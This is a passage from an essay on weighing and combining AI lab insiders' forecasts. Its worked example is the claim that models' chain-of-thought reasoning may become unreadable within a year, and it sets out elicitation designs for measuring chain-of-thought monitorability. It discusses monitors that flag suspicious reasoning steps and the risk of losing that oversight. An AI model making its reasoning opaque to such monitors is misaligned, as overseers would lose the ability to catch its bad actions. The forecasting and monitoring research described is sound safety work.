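| 3 | 1.42 | 26% |
| 5 | 1.19 | 23% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 20% |

With twenty people, the reporter is almost certain to hear an alarm whether or not it is true, so the quotation should hardly change anyone's mind. Picking out one alarm weakens the evidence less when false alarms are rare. If insiders give a particular warning 5% of the time when it is true and 1% when it is false, one person is 5 times as likely to give it when it is true, and at least one of twenty people is still about 3.5 times as likely to.

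The reporter could fix most of this by printing how many insiders expected trouble, because the same alarming quotation could appear in all three of the cases below. If 12 of 20 independent insiders expected trouble, the likelihood ratio would be 2^12 × 0.57^8, or about 47, and the listener's probability would rise from 20% to 92%. If 9 did, the probability would barely change, and if only 6 did, it would fall below 1%.

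Selecting the earliest forecast also distorts dates, even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose one standard deviation in researchers' best guesses is a factor of two. The earliest of five guesses then tends to be 1.16 standard deviations below the middle, so if the earliest is one year, the middle is probably around 2^1.16, or 2.2, years. If one year is the earliest of twenty guesses, the middle is probably around 3.6 years.

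Something like this may have happened with the "about a year" forecast. Drew had evidently talked to several researchers, but the article in The Information gives only the pessimistic researcher's date, so readers can't tell whether the others gave later dates or none at all.

### Step 4: Count shared information once

Five insiders who give the same warning may all have seen the same training run. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones.

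Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of s², and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of s²/m. These are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so no number of such colleagues can count as more than about 1.7. Two people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 also count as about 1.7. A reporter who has one source at OpenAI would learn more from calling one person at another lab than from interviewing the rest of the source's team.

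In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call it surprising that an extra expert usually adds very little when that expert's errors resemble the others'. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports the same pattern among professional economic forecasters. Their average prediction improves as more forecasters join, but the gains shrink sharply, which the paper attributes to how much their errors depend on each other.

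A listener can apply the formula to warnings by raising the likelihood ratio, which is 2, to the power m. This is approximate because the formula is for numerical estimates, such as dates, not yes-or-no warnings. The table assumes that nobody selected the speakers for being alarmed.

| Who gives the warning | Independent sources (m) | Combined ratio | A starting 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 1 | 2.0 | 33% |
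| Five colleagues, correlation 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 41% |
| Any number of colleagues, correlation 0.6 | At most 1.7 | At most 3.2 | At most 44% |
| Five people at different labs, correlation 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 63% |
| Five fully independent people | 5 | 32 | 89% |

Treating five colleagues as independent would more than double the probability, from 41% to 89%.

The correlation has to be a guess, because measuring it would take many past forecasts by the same people, and no such record is public. The correlation is between people's errors, not their opinions, so two insiders who agree because both are right needn't have correlated errors. The estimate should be higher for insiders who share a team, a set of internal results or a favourite scenario. With a correlation of 0.3, the five colleagues would count as 2.3 sources, and with 0.9, as 1.1.

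News stories that repeat each other are an extreme case of correlated sources. Gizmodo credited its story about OpenAI's technique to The Information, so the two reports have a correlation of 1 and count as one source, no matter how many other outlets repeat the story.

### Step 5: Combine and recalibrate in log odds

Some insiders give probabilities, which a listener can conveniently combine as log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, 50% is 0, 20% is −1.39 and 80% is +1.39. Multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio means adding the ratio's logarithm to the log odds, so independent pieces of evidence can be added together.

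The usual method is to average the forecasters' log odds and then multiply the result by a constant, a. If a is above 1, this pushes the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing. With a = 2.5, a combined forecast of 60% becomes 73%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a one-parameter method of this kind on predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it did better than several widely used alternatives.

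#### When pushing helps

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that forecasts near either end of the scale have more room to err towards the middle than away from it. Someone who should say 99%, for example, can be at most one point too high but many points too low. These errors pull the average towards the middle. Taking the median avoids this problem, and it improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament.

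The other reason affects medians too. Each person sensibly hedges because they know they are missing information, but the group as a whole is missing less. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two people each see a flip come up heads. Each should say there is a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. The right combined answer is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. The average is 2/3 in both cases, and you can't tell from the two forecasts which case applies.

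Baron and colleagues looked for the best value of a in forecasts of international events by nearly 2,000 people. For the average of self-described experts it was 2.43, which cut the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. For everyone else it was 3.08, which cut the score from 0.196 to 0.139. The experts' average needed less extremizing, presumably because they felt they were missing less information and so hedged less. After extremizing, the non-experts' average was slightly more accurate than the experts'. The researchers chose these values knowing the outcomes, so the gains would probably be smaller on new questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises a similar concern, that the freedom to choose a is a reason for scepticism.

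#### When pushing does harm

Lab insiders often base their forecasts on the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar recommend averaging the forecasts of close collaborators and saving stronger methods for people who have studied separate evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that if experts share enough information, the best combined forecast can be *less* extreme than their average.

Suppose five colleagues' forecasts average 70% because they all trust the same misleading internal result. With a = 2.5, this becomes 89%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty rises from 0.49 to 0.80. Raising the forecast to 89% improves the expected score only if events like this happen more than about 80% of the time.

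The result also depends on which probability the average is pushed away from. Baron and colleagues push away from 50%, but Lichtendahl and colleagues measure extremeness from the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. For a rare event, the two approaches can move the forecast in opposite directions. Suppose insiders average 33% for an event with a base rate of 20%. With a = 2.5, pushing away from 50% gives 15%, while pushing away from the base rate gives 59%. The second approach makes more sense here, because the insiders' evidence has raised their estimate above the base rate.

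#### A rule for insiders

A listener can put the discount for unreliability and the discount for shared information into one formula, with every term in log odds:

combined forecast = base rate + c × m × (insiders' average − base rate)

Here m is the number of independent sources from step 4, and c is the fraction of the insiders' departure from the base rate that the listener accepts. The value of c is 1 for forecasters known to be calibrated and 0 for people who know nothing useful. If someone says 50% when the base rate is 20%, the likelihood ratio of 2 in step 2 is equivalent to c = 0.5.

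The formula pushes the average away from the base rate only if c × m is above 1. With c = 0.5, c × m is 2.5 for five independent insiders, close to the value that worked best for Baron and colleagues' experts. For five colleagues with a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.74, so the listener should pull their average towards the base rate.

A record of past forecasts would make it possible to measure c rather than guess it, and might also reveal a consistent bias. On 176 questions about whether some change in world affairs would happen by a given date, 1,401 volunteers tended to overestimate the chance of change. Correcting each forecast for this bias and then averaging in log odds improved the Brier score by about 27% over a plain average. The correction turned an individual's 50% into about 33%. The forecast "Unreadable in about a year" has the same form, but applying this correction to it would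 be risky because forecasters of AI progress have mostly expected too little change.

Averaging in log odds also has a drawback when there are more than two outcomes, because the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three possible outcomes. These could be that models' text turns to gibberish first, that latent reasoning arrives first, or that neither happens. Suppose each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging in log odds gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%, while a plain average gives each exactly a third. This problem doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no question.

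### The "about a year" forecast, worked through

A reader of Drew's article in June 2025 could have used these steps to estimate the chance that leading models' reasoning would be illegible by the end of June 2026.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 12 months | The researcher's "about a year" |
| Researcher's own probability | 50% | Guess, reading the date as a median |
| Reader's starting probability | 20% | Guess, since there was no earlier case |
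| Chance of the remark if illegibility was coming | 60% | Guess |
| Chance of the remark if it wasn't | 30% | Guess |
| Researchers Drew heard from | 3 | Guess, based on the article's wording |
| Independent sources for the date | 1 | The article gives only one, and later stories repeat it |

With only one source, there is nothing to combine. The starting odds are 0.25. Selection from three people lowers the likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.42, so the odds become 0.36 and the probability 26%. This is equivalent to a risk of 2.5% a month, less than half the researcher's 5.6%.

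The text did not become illegible, so the reader's 26% forecast would have received a Brier penalty of 0.07. The penalty would have been 0.25 for adopting the researcher's 50% and 0.04 for ignoring the article. One outcome isn't enough to determine which policy is best, and the 26% depends heavily on the guesses behind it.

| Change to the inputs | Reader's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Starting probability of 5% | 7% |
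| Starting probability of 40% | 49% |
| False alarms 10% of the time | 46% |
| False alarms 50% of the time | 21% |
| Drew heard from this researcher only | 33% |
| Drew heard from 20 researchers | 20% |
| Start at 40%, false alarms 10%, one researcher | 80% |
| Start at 5%, false alarms 50%, 20 researchers | 5% |

The starting probability matters most, and it has to come from evidence other than the insider's remark. An hour of reading models' published reasoning might therefore improve the estimate more than an hour of interpreting the quotation. The false-alarm rate matters next most, and only a record of insiders' past warnings could establish it. Different inputs can produce anything from 5% to 80%, so a careful reader would write theirs down before doing the calculation, to avoid choosing inputs that give the answer they want.

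What the researcher meant can even reverse the direction of the update. If the researcher meant that a year was the earliest date worth planning for, with a 10% chance, that forecast was lower than the reader's own 20%. The reader should then have lowered their estimate to 14%, using the formula with c = 0.5 and before any allowance for selection.

### Acting on a low probability

A safety team can decide to prepare for an event that it doesn't expect. Preparation is worth its cost if

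probability > cost / (loss × share of the loss that preparation avoids)

Korbak and colleagues describe how an automated monitor can flag a suspicious step in a model's chain of thought, so that the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or review it more closely. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing readable reasoning without a substitute would cost a company $100 million, and that a $2 million project to build another kind of monitor would avoid half of that loss. The project is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 2/(100 × 0.5), or 4%. Both 26% and 7% are above that threshold, so the team doesn't need to settle how far to discount the researcher's forecast.

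Delaying a flagship model might avoid the same $50 million loss but cost $30 million. The delay is worth its cost only if the probability of that loss is above 60%, so a 26% forecast doesn't justify it. People can therefore agree about the forecast but disagree about what to do, or support the same cheap precaution despite very different forecasts.

Preparation takes time, which reduces its value. If the new monitor takes nine months to build, it can't help with a loss in month three. At a risk of 2.5% a month, the chance that the loss comes in the last three months of the first year is about 6%, which is still above the 4% threshold even without counting any benefit in later years. The probability must also be for an event that the preparation would help with. A monitor that reads activations may cover more such events than a tool for translating garbled text.

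Low thresholds for action affect which forecasting errors matter. Baron and colleagues show that the method with the best Brier score also leads to the best decisions if thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A safety team's thresholds for cheap precautions are probably bunched near the bottom. The difference between 2% and 8% has little effect on the Brier score, but for such a team it can decide whether a project goes ahead. The difference between 40% and 60% affects the score more, yet may not change any of the team's decisions.

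The rule is easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined loss will justify any precaution, however unlikely the loss is. Comparing precautions helps, since the same $2 million might avoid a larger expected loss elsewhere. Even so, the case for some preparation in case models' reasoning stops being readable looks strong. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes OpenAI as having no promising backup plan for chain-of-thought monitoring, although the company is investing more in other methods.

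Insiders who want others to prepare can give the probability of an early arrival and the time preparation takes, rather than predict an early date. For example, they could say, "There's a one in ten chance of this within a year, and a substitute takes nine months to build." That is a good argument for starting now, and nobody has to discount it for exaggeration.

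## What structured elicitation would add

Readers of the "about a year" forecast had to guess what the researcher meant, how many colleagues disagreed and how often such warnings prove wrong. Structured elicitation replaces some of those guesses with recorded answers. Organisers put the same defined questions to a group of experts, collect private estimates, give feedback, and combine the final answers by a rule chosen in advance. Researchers have tested several versions, mostly on subjects far from AI.

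### Private answers, then reasons

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s because people in meetings tend to defer to whoever is loudest or most senior. A facilitator sends questions to a panel, whose members answer anonymously. The facilitator then sends back the average answer, ideally with each person's reasons, and the panellists answer again. After about three rounds, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the last answers as the forecast.

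Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) found that Delphi groups beat a plain average of independent estimates in 12 studies and lost in two, with two ties, although seven of the 12 wins were partial or too small to be statistically significant. Delphi groups also beat ordinary meetings in five studies and lost in one, with two ties. An earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, so the choice of structured method may not matter much.

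Sharing forecasters' reasons seems to improve forecasts more than sharing their average. In one of their experiments, Rowe and Wright showed some people the group's average, showed others the group's reasons, and asked the rest only to answer again. People who saw reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to become more accurate. The other participants made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy.

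This is awkward for AI labs, because an engineer can often share a number more safely than the unpublished result behind it. Delphi also did no better than a plain average in a study where all the panellists had the same information, as five colleagues on one team roughly do. Most of the research used students, often answering almanac questions, so it is only a rough guide to how engineers would do.

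The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more recent relative of Delphi. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it. Participants answer privately, see each other's anonymous estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and then answer privately again. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, not to reach agreement.

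For a quantity, organisers ask each person for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in the range. They ask for the extremes first so that people think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a best guess. Organisers then convert all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an engineer thinks a monitor will catch 70% of a model's bad actions, gives a range of 60% to 85%, and is 60% sure that the truth lies in that range. To convert this to an 80% range, the organiser stretches each side by 80/60, which gives about 57% to 90%. For the probability of a single event, organisers leave out the question about confidence.

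*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 14 forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish at one site. Seventy-six people in eight groups took part by email over five weeks, and 58 completed both rounds. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards, a gain of one question out of the 13 that could be scored. Six of the eight groups also improved their best guesses.

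No control group answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. But discussion clearly fixed some mistakes. One participant corrected an estimate of the starfish count from 60 to 0.6, when the true value was 0.14. A question about "readable" reasoning would probably produce similar misunderstandings.

Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy in the reef study, and colleagues had not recommended the most accurate people. Combining the judgements of all 58 people was no better than using a typical group of five to nine. An organiser at an AI lab therefore does not need a large panel or famous experts. Following the guide, the organiser would recruit people with varied knowledge, and the reef study suggests starting with 10 to 12 per group because about a quarter will drop out.

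### Weighting experts by their test results

A test might show which experts are accurate, even if their credentials don't. In the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer the real questions along with test questions from their field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, experts usually give three values that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

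Each expert then gets two scores. *Statistical accuracy* is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss about once. The chance of two or more misses is 26%, and the chance of four or more is 1.3%. *Information* is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the two scores multiplied together, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. In this simplified version, four misses instead of two reduce an expert's weight about twentyfold, so one or two people can supply most of the forecast.

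Fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate on these tests, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. The combined forecasts did better. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) weighted experts by their performance on 80% of each study's test questions, scored the combined forecasts on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand.

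On new questions, performance weighting typically improved the combined score by 44% over equal weighting. When Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and to score them, the gain was more than threefold, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared on new questions. The remaining gain came from narrower ranges, which doubled the information score, but statistical accuracy was only about three-quarters that of equal weighting. Insiders' ranges are probably too narrow already, so giving up accuracy for even narrower ranges may be a bad choice for a safety team.

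Other researchers have found less benefit. Robert Clemen looked at 14 earlier studies and found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference between the two across 40 studies. They all removed one test question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and scored the forecast on the removed question.

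Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against performance weighting. In his example, two experts put a coin's chance of heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast on the removed tail. The objection is sound, but Cooke is defending his own model, and different teams' software has produced different results from the same data.

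Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights for a more practical reason. Organisers seldom have comparable past records for everyone on a panel, and a good record may be luck. In one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, performance weighting looked better on the full set of questions, but equal weights did better however the researchers split them. Test questions also have to resemble the real one, because an engineer who can predict next month's coding scores may know little about how well a monitor will work next year. Organisers who elicit forecasts from lab staff should publish both the equal-weighted and performance-weighted results and track which does better over time.

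Organisers must also decide how to combine ranges. The reef study averaged the groups' lower limits and upper limits, a method that Colson and Cooke criticise because it makes the combined range too narrow. Suppose one engineer expects a change in two to six months and another in 20 to 24. Averaging the limits gives 11 to 15 months, which neither engineer expects. Averaging the probabilities for each month would keep both possibilities. Averaging the limits failed a standard test of statistical accuracy in 18 of the 33 studies.

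### Training and teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, which ran large experiments on how to improve individual forecasters, using 199 questions about world affairs. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training. The most effective training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

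The table gives Brier scores from the second year. Mellers and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, so the scores here are half of theirs.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In teams, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
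| Superforecasters in teams | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone reduced the score by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and both together by 28%. That is a good improvement for 45 minutes of training and a discussion page. The superforecasters' score was about half that of untrained people working alone, but they were the top 2% from the year before, and they made almost eight forecasts per question while others made fewer than two. Putting ordinary engineers in a team would not be enough to match the superforecasters' result.

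Updating forecasts also matters. When forecasters said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the time a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. An insider's confident remark from last spring may therefore deserve less trust than one made today, even if the insider hasn't publicly withdrawn it.

Training doesn't help people foresee every surprise. One question was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone.

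### Rewards when nobody can check the answer

The Brier score rewards honesty only if someone eventually learns what happened. A question about 2040 takes too long to resolve, and the answer to a question about a lab's private prototype may never become public.

One substitute is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the closer they come to the median forecast of a separate, skilled panel. If a forecaster expects that panel to think carefully and answer honestly, her best strategy is usually to work out the most reasonable answer herself. Organisers can score everyone the same week, even on questions about the distant future.

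But reciprocal scoring gives insiders a reason to hide what they know. Suppose an engineer has seen a prototype and puts the chance of unreadable reasoning at 60%, but expects a panel of outsiders to say 20%. If the panel's median is 20%, as she expects, her honest answer gets a penalty of (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16, while an answer of 20% gets none. Matching her with people who have seen the same results would reduce the problem, but would reward her for repeating whatever her colleagues believe. The method suits outsiders better because they all work from the same public evidence.

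For insiders, a random audit would be better. An examiner with access to the lab picks one private question in ten at random, finds the true answer, and scores everyone on it. Because forecasters don't know in advance which questions will be picked, they do best by answering all of them honestly. The average penalty is a tenth of what it would be if every question were scored, but the same forecast minimises it.

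Large payments may not be necessary. Mellers and colleagues paid forecasters a flat fee of $150 to $250 a year regardless of accuracy, and relied on public rankings to encourage accuracy. A flat fee also avoids giving engineers a financial incentive to want their own safety methods to fail.

### AI forecasters as a cheap comparison

Organisers can also put every question to an AI forecasting system, which searches for relevant news, makes several forecasts and combines them. Hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, so an equally accurate AI system would be a useful baseline.

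Some AI systems seem to have reached the level of superforecasters. ForecastBench, a continuing test, takes some questions from data series such as share prices and others, often about one-off events, from prediction sites. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction sites, where judgement matters more.

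Good Judgment, whose product competes with these systems, had already objected to such comparisons in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Quick access to data helps on many of the questions. So many systems enter that one may come out ahead by luck. The test also leaves out things human teams do well, such as discussing a question and updating the answer. The institute accepts that the 2024 baseline is becoming less reliable and planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

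In a Metaculus tournament between January and April 2026, people and bots answered the same 99 questions, which avoids the problem of the old baseline. As a team, the ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It is equivalent to one side giving 50.6% to an event that happens and the other giving it 50%. A year earlier the gap was 20 points, or about 61% against 50%. As individuals, though, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

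AI forecasters have two weaknesses that matter for questions about readable reasoning. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved, but the institute's next test was still under way in November. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one within months.

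An AI forecaster is still a useful baseline here because it uses only public information. If insiders' forecasts about their own models are no more accurate than the AI's, their access adds little to their accuracy.

### A design for lab staff

Some parts of such an elicitation already exist. The LEAP panel includes industry leaders, and Anthropic has polled its research staff about their productivity. An elicitation on readable reasoning would need to keep lab staff separate from other experts and ask them about a property that someone can measure. It could work like this:

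1. An outside evaluator measures the monitorability of ten openly available models and keeps the results secret. These become the test questions. They are close to the real subject, and their answers exist before anyone forecasts.
2. Organisers recruit 10 to 12 people at each of several labs, from different teams, and an equal number of outside researchers with similar experience. Both panels get the same short training and the same summary of public evidence.
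3. Everyone answers privately. An independent organisation holds the answers, and employers never see an individual's forecast.
4. Participants see the anonymous estimates and discuss whatever reasons they are free to share. They then give final private answers.
5. The organisers publish each panel's combined forecast beside one from an AI system, and repeat the exercise every quarter.

The matched panel is the most valuable part, because existing surveys and tournaments don't show how much access to unpublished results improves forecasts. Measuring this would be slow. Suppose insiders' Brier scores are better by 0.03 on average, but the difference varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after (2 × 0.15/0.03)² = 100 questions. At 12 resolved questions a quarter, that would take more than two years, and longer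 if several questions depend on the same event.

#### Sample question: the trend

*What monitorability score will OpenAI's most capable public model have on 30 June 2027, 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2028? For each date, give the values that you think the score has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. How likely is it that the score will be at least 0.10 lower than GPT-6 Astra's?*

These dates are 6, 12 and 24 months after a start in January 2027. The resolution criteria would be:

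- The model is the one that OpenAI's website describes as its most capable on that date, among those open to any paying customer. If the description is unclear, the evaluator chooses before testing.
- The score is Guan and colleagues' metric (catch rate times clearance rate), averaged over a fixed set of private tests.
- The evaluator tests both models with the same monitor, the same instructions and the default reasoning setting, and the monitor reads the raw chain of thought.
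- The evaluator publishes the average of three runs within 60 days.
- If OpenAI doesn't provide the raw text, the organisers cancel the question. A separate question asks how likely that is.

The last rule matters because a company might refuse access when it expects a bad result. Asking for both a range and a probability lets organisers catch inconsistent answers. If Astra scores 0.70 and someone's median estimate for the next model is 0.58, that person should give more than a 50% chance of a score of 0.60 or lower.

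#### Sample question: a company decision

*How likely is it that, by 31 December 2027, OpenAI will start using a model with more than three times the opaque serial depth of GPT-4? If it does, how likely is it that the first such model will score at least 0.10 lower for monitorability than GPT-6 Astra? If it doesn't, how likely is it that OpenAI's most capable public model on that date will score that much lower?*

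- An outside examiner calculates opaque serial depth (the longest computation without readable text) from confidential design documents, counts any hidden chain that continues from one token to the next, and publishes only whether the model is above the limit.
- A model counts as in use if paying customers or at least 100 OpenAI employees can use it for ordinary work.
- The evaluator measures monitorability as in the previous question, within 60 days of the first such use or, if there is none, of the deadline.
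- The organisers score the first answer and whichever of the other two applies. They cancel the one that doesn't.

Asking about the decision and its effect separately lets people answer the part they know about. Suppose the panel gives a 30% chance of the deeper model, a 60% chance of a large drop if it arrives, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability of a large drop is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 15%, or 28.5%. If OpenAI then announces such a model, a safety team can raise its estimate to 60% without waiting for the next survey.

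The difference between 60% and 15% wouldn't necessarily be the effect of the design. OpenAI might use a deeper model only if early tests showed it was easy to monitor, which would make depth look safer than it is. It might also introduce one with much better pretraining, which would make depth look worse. Alexander describes the same problem with forecasts of what an election result would do to the economy. Organisers could add conditions, such as equal ability without written reasoning, but each condition would leave fewer cases to score.

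### What an elicitation can't repair

Confidentiality would limit both what forecasters could discuss and what could be published. Engineers from different labs could argue about published evidence, but not about the private results that make their forecasts worth collecting. Even an anonymous median could reveal a secret, because if a lab's panel moved from 20% to 80% in one quarter, rivals would know that something had happened. Labs might allow publication only after a delay, which would make the forecast less useful.

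People can also refuse to take part. The reef researchers invited 305 people, and only 58 finished. If eight of 20 invited engineers answer and their average forecast is 30%, the average for all 20 could be anywhere from 12% to 72%. Organisers should report how many people declined at each lab, since a company that discourages its staff from answering may have something to hide or may only be worried about legal risk.

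A good procedure also doesn't supply an idea that nobody on the panel has had. Korbak and colleagues' list of threats to monitorability, for example, left out better pretraining. Anonymous rounds might have helped if one of the authors had thought of it but kept quiet. Including outsiders makes it less likely that the whole panel will miss something, but they read many of the same papers and may make the same mistake.

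Finally, some respondents can change the outcome they are forecasting. An executive who forecasts a 10% chance of a deeper model may be the person who decides whether to build it. A published forecast of 70% might also lead the company to change its training. Conditional questions help with the executive's decision, because the other respondents can forecast what would happen under each choice. They don't help when the company reacts to the forecast itself, so organisers would need to record any changes it makes in response.
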